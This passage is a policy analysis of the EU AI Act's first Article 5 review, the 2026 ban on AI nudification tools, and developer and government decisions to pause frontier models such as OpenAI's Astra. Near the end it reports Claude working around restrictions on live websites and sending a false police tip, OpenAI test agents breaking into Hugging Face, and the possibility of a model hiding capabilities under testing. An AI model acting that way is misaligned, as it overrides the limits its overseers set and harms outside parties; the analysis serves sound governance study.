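- One member state and many respondents were worried about chatbots that offer therapy or companionship. The Commission thought the most harmful ones might already be illegal and promised to monitor the rest.

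The Commission also stated that a fuller evaluation would be possible only once the bans had applied for at least a year. By 20 May 2026 they had applied for more than 15 months. But the Commission had collected most of its evidence by mid-2025, when they had applied for less than a year, and enforcement had still not begun when it published. Even so, a yearly review that uses evidence nearly a year old will tend to find it too early to decide.

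### The proposal to ban AI built for malware

One member state, which the Commission does not name, suggested considering a ban on AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware (software that damages or breaks into computers). Of the suggestions, this was the closest to a ban on a dangerous capability. The Commission replied that other EU laws seemed to cover the risk sufficiently, and flagged the issue for monitoring.

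It gave two examples. A 2013 directive requires member states to criminalize attacks on computer systems, as well as the production and sale of programs designed mainly for such attacks. The Cyber Solidarity Act helps countries detect and respond to attacks. The directive probably covers someone who builds and sells an AI tool for criminals. It fits less well where a company releases a general chatbot that is good at writing malware, since the company did not design it mainly for that. The member state's suggestion would not have covered that company either, because it applied only to systems "intended" for malware.

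The Commission's reasoning is hard to reconcile with its treatment of sexual deepfakes. EU criminal law already covers much of the conduct involved in making and spreading them, yet the Commission still saw a gap. It could justify a ban under the AI Act on the grounds that criminal law mostly punishes the person who makes the image, while a ban also reaches the company that supplies the tool, but the same argument applies to malware. The evidence is a better reason to treat the two differently. Sexual deepfakes came up repeatedly in both the consultation and the incident data, whereas the report attributes the malware idea to a single government.

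That evidence is now out of date. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders from three non-profits, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories argue that the latest models became dangerously capable of cyberattacks during 2026, and that some AI systems attacked European computer systems after their developers lost control of them. They ask the EU to fully enforce its existing rules on advanced models, including by removing models from the market if necessary. They do not appear to ask for a new ban under Article 5.

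### Whether the review considered general-purpose models

The Commission's report does not mention general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. It therefore does not discuss whether the EU should ban any of their capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons.

This follows largely from how the Act is organised. It regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025). The models have their own chapter, under which the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the EU market since August 2026 (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The yearly review covers only Article 5 and Annex III.

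Still, the Commission could have raised the issue of dangerous capabilities. A product built on a general-purpose model is an AI system, so Article 5 can apply to it. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the right to life, so a system that gave effective help with a biological weapon could plausibly meet the Commission's first condition. Whether it met the second would depend on how well the chapter on general-purpose models worked, which nobody could know in 2025.

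### How the ban on sexual deepfakes came about

The ban on AI nudification tools was added to a bill that the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025 to amend the AI Act, chiefly by postponing the high-risk rules and simplifying others. According to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026), users of Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X, generated thousands of nude images of people, including children, in early 2026, which caused an international outcry. Lawmakers and governments then pushed to add a ban to the bill.

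Official documents date most of the later steps. The regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), records when each institution approved it. digitalGOV, the Portuguese government's digital portal, gives the date of the political agreement in *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review* (2026).

| Date | The Commission's review | The ban |
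|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2025 | Sample of incidents ends | – |
| 18 July 2025 | Consultation closes | – |
| August 2025 | Commission misses the deadline | – |
| 19 November 2025 | – | Commission proposes the bill without the ban |
| Early 2026 | – | Grok scandal |
| March 2026 | Commission tells a lawmaker that the Act does not cover sexual deepfakes | Lawmakers and governments are pushing for a ban |
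| 7 May 2026 | – | Negotiators agree on the ban |
| 20 May 2026 | Commission adopts its report | – |
| 16 June 2026 | – | Parliament approves the bill |
| 29 June 2026 | – | Council approves the bill |
| 8 July 2026 | – | Date of the regulation |
| 2 December 2026 | – | Ban applies |

The negotiators agreed on the ban 13 days before the Commission adopted its report. The digitalGOV summary suggests that the Commission took the agreement into account, but the report does not mention it, and a footnote still describes the bill as under negotiation. The Commission had probably finished most of the text earlier.

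Parliament approved the bill by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The vote covered the whole package, including the postponement of the high-risk rules until December 2027 and August 2028, so the abstentions do not measure opposition to the ban.

### What the new ban prohibits

The ban covers realistic images, videos and audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person engaged in sexual activity, without that person's explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. Anyone who uses an AI system to make either kind of material breaks the law, whatever the system was designed for.

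A company that supplies an AI system breaks the law if it intended the system to produce such material, or if the system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without significant modification and the company has not taken reasonable and adequate precautions. The recitals, which explain the reasons for the law, mention precautions such as removing certain images from the training data, training the model to refuse requests for the material, and filtering what it produces.

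According to the recitals, companies may therefore still develop systems that can generate such images, provided they don't release them without safeguards. For general image generators, the ban works much like the American treatment standards for hazardous waste, since a company that takes enough care can continue, but it does prohibit apps made specifically to undress people in photographs.

Breaking the new rules can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Enforcement may be patchy at first. A week before the ban took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing it.

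### Whether the review contributed to the ban

Parliament and the governments may have produced the ban without help from the review. The dates and the Commission's conduct support this reading. By July 2025 the Commission had received complaints about AI-generated nude images from several respondents, and its sample of incidents was complete, yet it left the ban out of the bill it proposed that November. The Grok scandal came between that proposal and the push for a ban, and it explains the change much better than the review does. Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* credits Michael McNamara, the Irish lawmaker who steered the bill through Parliament, with leading the effort.

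The other reading is that the Commission's work helped by confirming that a gap existed. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*, reported on 11 March that the Commission had written to Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, that the current bans did not cover sexual deepfakes. Without that confirmation, opponents of a new ban might have argued that the ban on manipulation already applied. The letter also dealt with the timing of the review, so the yearly duty may have given Lagodinsky an occasion to ask.

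There is also a small link in the text between the review duty and the ban. The recital that introduces the ban notes that Article 112(1) requires the EU to keep Article 5 under review, then states that widespread use of these AI systems makes an amendment necessary. But it cites no finding by the Commission, and one would expect any amendment to Article 5 to mention the duty.

The first reading is more convincing. Lawmakers and governments were already pressing for the ban when the letter became public, so the Commission's opinion could at most strengthen their case. The Commission also takes part in negotiations on EU laws and could have given the same opinion without a duty to review the list. Without Article 112(1), the ban would very probably still have passed, in much the same form and at about the same time.

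The review might have mattered more if it had been on time. A report in August 2025 that identified the gap would have come before both the November proposal and the scandal. The Commission would have had to explain why it was amending the AI Act without closing a gap it had just found. That might not have changed the proposal, but it would have tested whether the duty could lead to a ban.

The ban also depended on a bill that happened to be open to amendment at the time of the Grok scandal. Only the Commission can formally propose EU legislation, but Parliament and the Council can add to an existing proposal. If the scandal had happened a year earlier or later, lawmakers who wanted a ban would probably have had to wait for the Commission to propose it. The Commission's yearly review could be more important in that situation, because it would give lawmakers a regular opportunity to ask for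 a proposal.

### The second review

The Commission wrote in its first report that the next assessment was due in 2026 and that it would publish the findings once they were final. It does not appear to have published a second report by early December. If the yearly deadline falls in August, as it did for the first review, the second report is about four months late.

There are signs of preparatory work. Member states exchanged experiences with the banned practices at an AI Board meeting on 18 November, according to Uuk. Two days earlier, the Commission met its Advisory Forum, a group of outside experts and interested parties. The Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* lists discussions of AI capabilities, incidents, the automation of AI research, AI companions and AI agents, but not the second review.

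The Commission will have somewhat better evidence this time. Enforcement of the original bans began in August 2026, although a few months of enforcement may not produce many cases. The Commission also promised to monitor the malware question, among other issues, and has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents. It could use the answers in the second review, but Article 112(1) does not require it to look beyond the two lists or to propose a ban on anything it finds.

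## Decisions to pause or withhold advanced AI models

The European Commission's yearly review leaves out general-purpose AI models. The company that makes such a model mostly decides whether to stop developing or releasing it. Between June and October 2026, developers and the US government delayed, restricted or withdrew several advanced models. A developer's standing rules clearly contributed to one of these decisions. Incidents and government pressure explain most of the others.

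### What 16 companies promised in Seoul

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu.ai signed the commitments set out in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to define when a model's risks would be intolerable. If a company could not keep the risks below that threshold, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. In its press release, the UK government described this as a promise for extreme cases.

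The promise applies once a model crosses a threshold, so it is stronger than a duty to consider. But each company decides whether its own model has crossed the threshold, and the commitments set no penalty for a company that goes ahead anyway.

Many signatories never turned the promise into a detailed rule. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared 12 companies' safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found conditions for halting development in eight. Two of those eight, Magic and NVIDIA, were not among the 16 original signatories, so by METR's count only six signatories had written down when they would halt development. Anthropic has since withdrawn most of its rule.

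### Which rules require a developer to stop

| Rule | Who judges the risk | Does it require a stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | The developer | Yes, above the developer's own threshold, but with no penalty |
| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | The developer | Only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | The developer | Yes, until the developer judges its safeguards sufficient |
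| Google DeepMind's framework, April 2026 | The developer | It requires plans to reduce the risk, and METR counts the company among those with conditions for halting |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | The developer, supervised by the Commission | Yes, if a developer that has signed finds the risk unacceptable |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The developer | No, but the developer must follow its own published framework |
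| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer | No, it requires a published framework and incident reports |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | The developer, with outside audits from 2028 | No, it requires a published process and audits |

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model with "High" dangerous capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI also needs adequate safeguards to continue developing it. A group of OpenAI's leaders recommends the safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above medium risk.

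Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also defines dangerous levels of capability, and the company prepares plans to reduce the risk when a model reaches one. A newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the latest version an improvement but objects that it still relies on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further on paper. Signatories promise to proceed with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise they must take appropriate measures, which can include withholding or withdrawing the model. But signing is voluntary, and developers write their own criteria for acceptable risk. The AI Act requires makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce these risks whether or not they sign, and the Commission can now restrict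 a model's access to the EU market.

The American state laws mainly require developers to publish what they do. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that large developers in New York will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). New York came closest to a prohibition with a bill its legislature passed in June 2025, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed that provision.

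California's law could still force a pause indirectly. It requires developers to follow the framework they publish, so a developer that promised in its framework to pause could be fined for not doing so. This gives developers a reason to promise less in that framework, or to make the promise in another document. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish separate documents to comply with the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the Californian law and the EU code, and overlaps only partly with its voluntary framework.

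### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best-known promise to hold back AI models is in Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, it later called this commitment perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

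Under the policy, Anthropic would test a model for dangerous capabilities each time the effective computing power used in training increased fourfold. It designed the tests to give a warning before the model became dangerous. If a model failed a test and the next level of safeguards was not ready, Anthropic would pause training and study the risk. It could resume after concluding that the test was too cautious, provided it wrote new tests and updated the policy. If the danger was real, training would stay paused until the safeguards were in place. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

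Anthropic's policy had an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe with AI. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), a blog post for the research organisation GovAI, explain that this exception later became much broader. From the second version of the policy, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the same danger thresholds without equivalent protection. The introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" it had adequate safeguards.

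Anthropic removed that commitment to pause on 24 February 2026. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), instead states that the company "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer. Anthropic had added similar language in April, when it explained that it had always been free to pause.

Anthropic still makes two firmer commitments about "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate its research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its safeguards are as good as theirs. Neither condition is likely to hold in a close race with one careless competitor, which is when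 a pause might be most needed.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's main reason for the change was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) also said that its tests could not establish whether some models had crossed a threshold, that the federal government had made little progress on AI safety, and that a single company could not meet the strictest security requirements alone. A study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, had found that meeting its highest security standard was "currently not possible".

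Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. The US Fish and Wildlife Service may avoid jeopardy findings for a similar reason.

Events in February suggest that this was a real problem. Under the old policy, if a model could do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to make a written case that it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. On 10 February Anthropic decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed that threshold, but said that ruling it out was getting harder and was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with a much higher one. Anthropic had published a report on the model's risks anyway, and it had other motives for rewriting the policy. Even so, it raised the threshold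 shortly before it might have had to act on it, and nobody outside the company could prevent this.

Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke a promise, and that some now think developers' safety commitments are worthless. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their own promises. They also think that a pause would have been a credible warning to governments, and that a published report is not.

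But they came to view the change more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also welcome its new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must explain every three to six months why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. Anthropic's chief executive and one other senior officer approve the reports. The board and a separate trust must also approve them if the case for going ahead depends heavily on what competitors are doing.

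The old promise seems to have had some effect, though Anthropic mentions no pause in its own assessment of the policy's first two and a half years. The company credits the promise with speeding up the development of filters that block help with biological and chemical weapons. It activated them in May 2025 as a precaution, without being sure that its models had crossed the threshold. The filters resemble the affordable improvements that factories made under planning duties for toxic chemicals. But this evidence comes from the company, which might have built the filters without the policy.

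### How OpenAI slowed down Astra

OpenAI's Astra, released in September 2026 as GPT-6 Astra, is the clearest case of a framework leading to a stop. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

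OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown and that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. A White House official said OpenAI had informed the government voluntarily.

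Not long before, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved in the break-in. OpenAI responded to it by pausing reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down.

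The two causes can be partly separated. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the two-week training pause to the incident. The extra restrictions on Astra, which OpenAI imposed within a day, followed directly from the finding under its framework. The incident and the finding probably both contributed to the longer delay of OpenAI's largest planned training run, which restarted on 28 August. The incident may have led OpenAI to read its framework more strictly, but the framework provided its only agreed threshold for deciding that Astra needed special treatment.

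On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level but that its safeguards were now good enough. It released the model two days later, 27 days after announcing its first doubts. At first, only selected testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the limits would also hinder some businesses and agencies trying to fix their own systems.

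So the trigger led to a delay and better safeguards but not a ban, much like the American rules that let companies bury hazardous waste once they had treated it. The safeguards were substantial. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Other filters would catch some of the rest. But OpenAI chose the tests, ran most of them and decided what result was sufficient.

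### What caused the other stops

| Stop or limit in 2026 | When | What produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic releases only a safer version of Mythos | June | The developer's own judgement |
| Anthropic withdraws its two most advanced models | 12 June to 1 July | Direct state power |
| OpenAI limits the first release of GPT-5.6 | Mid-2026 | A government request |
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning | Two weeks in summer | An incident |
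| OpenAI restricts work on Astra and delays its release | 7 August to 3 September | A standing framework, reinforced by an incident |
| Anthropic suspends internet access in its internal evaluations | October | A series of incidents |

Anthropic's caution over Mythos did not depend on a duty. An Anthropic executive told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" in releasing Mythos, its most capable model at hacking. Yet Anthropic's policy contained no threshold for cyberattacks at the time. Williams and Freund had noticed in the spring that the February rewrite of the policy removed references to cyber operations. Anthropic may have wanted to prevent harm, protect its reputation or avoid trouble with the government. Any of these motives could lead a company to hold back a model that its written rules allow it to release.

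The government's interventions were the most forceful. On 12 June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models by using export controls, which are laws restricting what companies may supply to foreigners. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the United States now licenses advanced models in practice, although a presidential order that June called for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

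The June withdrawal came from the government's general power over exports, not from a standing duty to consider a ban on dangerous AI. That power let the government act at once, without first completing a public study. The drawback of acting this quickly is that outsiders can't tell whether the government is applying a consistent standard. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that the administration would not disclose how its new testing framework works. A duty to publish reasons would help, even if it didn't make a ban more likely.

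Anthropic's October decision followed misbehaviour by its own models. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which made testing safer without taking any model off the market. In one case, a model sent a false tip to a police website in July, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). The police complained that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, and a pause prompted by an incident cannot begin until someone notices the incident.

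### Proposals that would change who has to prove what

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). It would not require outside evaluators to have a licence, and it would override some state laws. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough". Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

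Anthropic's bill would give the government explicit power to block models, which is more than the state laws do. But the standard of proof is very demanding. OpenAI restricted Astra because it could not rule out a critical capability. A government lawyer with the same evidence would probably lose under the bill, because uncertainty about a model's capabilities does not show that a catastrophe is imminent. The EPA had a similar problem when it defended its 1989 asbestos ban.

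Some campaigners want a court to order a halt without waiting for Congress. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and on company leaders' own warnings about the danger to humanity. A victory would stop far more development than any framework has, but if those warnings help the campaigners win, developers may become less candid in public, including in the risk reports they now publish.

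### Whether environmental experience applies to AI

Speed is one reason to doubt the comparison with chemical law. Developers replace AI models every few months, while a solvent stays just as toxic throughout a review. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to measure how much its models helped with dangerous biology, and found that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Recent reviews under the Stockholm Convention took at least two years. At that pace, regulators would mostly judge models that people had stopped using. The default rule on whether a product stays on sale during review therefore matters more for AI than for chemicals, because a model may complete its whole commercial life before the decision.

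Stopping can also be faster in AI. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off and later restore it, as Anthropic did in June, whereas cancelling the Jackdaw gas field would have wasted a finished platform. A temporary pause is therefore more realistic for AI than for most construction projects. The company loses this advantage if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because other people can then keep copies.

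Anthropic's main argument against pausing alone is competition, which resembles the Whitehaven mining company's claim that its coal would only replace coal from elsewhere. Anthropic rejected a similar excuse in 2023, when it wrote that danger from other companies' models did not make danger from its own acceptable. Its present argument is more plausible than Whitehaven's in one respect, because a developer that falls behind may lose influence over how others build AI. But that influence is hard to measure, and any developer can claim to have it.

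A rule that binds all competitors would largely resolve the objection. The Montreal Protocol came close to this by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. Anthropic agrees that outside bodies should ideally govern every leading developer. Williams and Freund reply that it should then campaign harder for strong regulation, and Anthropic's leaked bill has done little to answer that criticism. OpenAI held back Astra for weeks at what it called "great cost", which suggests that a single company can withstand a short pause but is little evidence of whether one could stop for a year.

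The environmental evidence seems most relevant to developers judging their own products. When American agencies disagreed with the marine wildlife service, they had usually expected less harm from their own projects than the service did. AI developers have at least as much to gain from a favourable finding, and most frameworks have no equivalent of the wildlife service. Williams and Freund describe Anthropic as "grading its own homework". Astra is a partial counterexample, since OpenAI gave its own model the most serious rating. But OpenAI then judged its own safeguards sufficient, and that judgement determined whether it could sell the model.

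Uncertain tests make self-assessment harder to check. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which a model passes quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, but the results don't establish that it is high. Tests also become less useful over time. Astra scored 100% on a public test of hacking ability, and OpenAI had to write a new one with more recent flaws in case the model had seen the answers in training. In 2023, Anthropic raised the possibility that a future model might recognise a test and hide what it can do. Toxicologists also deal with uncertainty, but they don't have to allow for a chemical behaving differently because it is being tested.

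Under such uncertainty, the result depends heavily on who has to prove what. A trigger that requires proof of danger will rarely lead to a stop, while OpenAI's "cannot rule out" trigger led to one within a day. EU pesticide law puts the burden of proof on the maker, but this would be difficult to copy for AI because no accepted test can show that a general-purpose model is safe. A strict requirement to prove safety might also block harmless models.

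The last difference is how bad and how permanent the harm could be. Regulators banned asbestos after decades of deaths, and governments tightened the ozone treaty after scientists measured the damage. Waiting for that kind of evidence is much riskier if the first serious accident could be a catastrophe. Anthropic's original policy therefore covered the danger of merely possessing a model, since thieves could steal it before release. The Endangered Species Act also guards against irreversible loss, but biologists can usually count the remaining animals, whereas developers have to estimate the danger of a model nobody has used.
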